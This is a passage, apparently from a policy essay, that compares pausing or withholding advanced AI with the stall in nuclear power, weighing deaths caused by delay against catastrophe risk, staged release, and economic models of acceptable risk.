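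2^T = 1 + 2 × (2³ − 1) = 15, so T ≈ 3.9 years

Halving the effort delays the AI by only 11 months, because capacity keeps growing.

A long stall is still possible. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. Bostrom describes how a pause under a single authority could go on indefinitely. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, each generation of leaders may choose to wait again. He expects competition to prevent this unless one country, company or international body controls the timing.

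### Releasing a withheld model later

A decision against a reactor can last for decades, because the utility may build a coal plant instead and run it for 40 years, while the workers and suppliers who would have built the reactor move to other work. A company that withholds an AI model still has it, and can release it next month if new evidence shows that it is safe. Releasing a model is much harder to undo, particularly when users can download it. This favours waiting when the evidence is poor and likely to improve soon.

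However, the deaths that occur while a model is withheld are permanent, and a defender of the comparison would say that this is its point. Each death is the same loss whether the delay comes from a coal plant that runs for decades or a safety review that takes a year. But more people die during a longer delay, so the nuclear case is a much better warning against a ban with no end date than against a review with a deadline.

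A company can also release an AI system to some people and not others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a formal model of releasing AI that anyone can download, includes the option of giving a system first to selected defenders, such as people who protect computer networks. It counts both a yearly loss from delay and the harm that builds up before release, since withholding a system keeps it from people who would use it well.

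Governments might also restrict only the most dangerous kinds of AI. A commenter on the essay *The costs of caution* argues that slowing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, need not delay medical AI, robots or self-driving cars, but admits that this fails if a language model could automate medical research. That exception matters more now that general-purpose models do a growing share of scientific work. A company could still let medical researchers use such a model under supervision while withholding it from the public, which would save some of the lives with much less risk.

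### Benefits known only from forecasts

Researchers can roughly estimate the lives saved by nuclear power because they have a good idea of what it replaced. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a future AI system, because its main benefits would be discoveries that people haven't made yet.

Forecasters in the 1970s expected far more from nuclear power than it delivered, and forecasts of AI's benefits could be too high for similar reasons. They could also be too low, and a government that treated every benefit it could not measure as zero would repeat one of the mistakes it made with reactors.

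In economic models, how much risk is worth taking with AI depends on the kind of benefit it brings. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when society should continue with AI that could bring rapid growth but might also cause extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If someone with ten times the income is only a little happier, even enormous growth isn't worth much risk of death. The tolerable risk rises sharply if AI also reduces mortality.

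Houlden's extension of that model, *The AI Dilemma*, allows for economic growth without AI and for pauses to work on safety. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because delaying the launch no longer means permanent stagnation. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments from other research would also justify a much longer wait, since more people would live to see the launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, and his main results assume there won't be any.

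### Why delay could cost more for AI

The benefits of aligned AI could be far larger than those of nuclear power. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 800 times the number Kharecha and Hansen estimate reactors saved annually in the 2000s. An AI system that prevented only 1% of those deaths would save 600,000 people a year, about eight times as many as the reactors did.

Coal plants gave people the same electricity that reactors would have, but badly harmed their health. A patient whose cure depends on a withheld AI system may have no substitute. Human researchers might eventually find the cure, but perhaps not in that patient's lifetime.

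A pause also leaves people exposed to the AI that already exists. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of each new step in capability from the danger of systems already in use, and a pause removes only the first. Another month of pause is worthwhile if the safety research done in that month reduces later danger by more than the extra month of exposure adds. If criminals are already using AI to attack computer networks, or could soon use it to design diseases, a more capable aligned system might protect people better than a pause would. Reactors offered little protection of this kind, apart from reducing dependence on imported fuel.

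Barnett expects a sudden advance after a pause, because laboratories could then use all the computing power built up in the meantime. This would also leave less time to notice problems. The nuclear stall had the opposite effect on reactor construction, because builders lost skills. Pausing the construction of new data centres as well as the training of new models would limit the jump, but it would be harder to enforce.

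Waiting also harms some people more than others. Bostrom argues that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people, because they have less time to wait and less to lose. A healthy official of 45 can expect to survive a ten-year pause, while many patients with a serious illness can't. But the children who would lose the most from a catastrophe have no say in the decision either.
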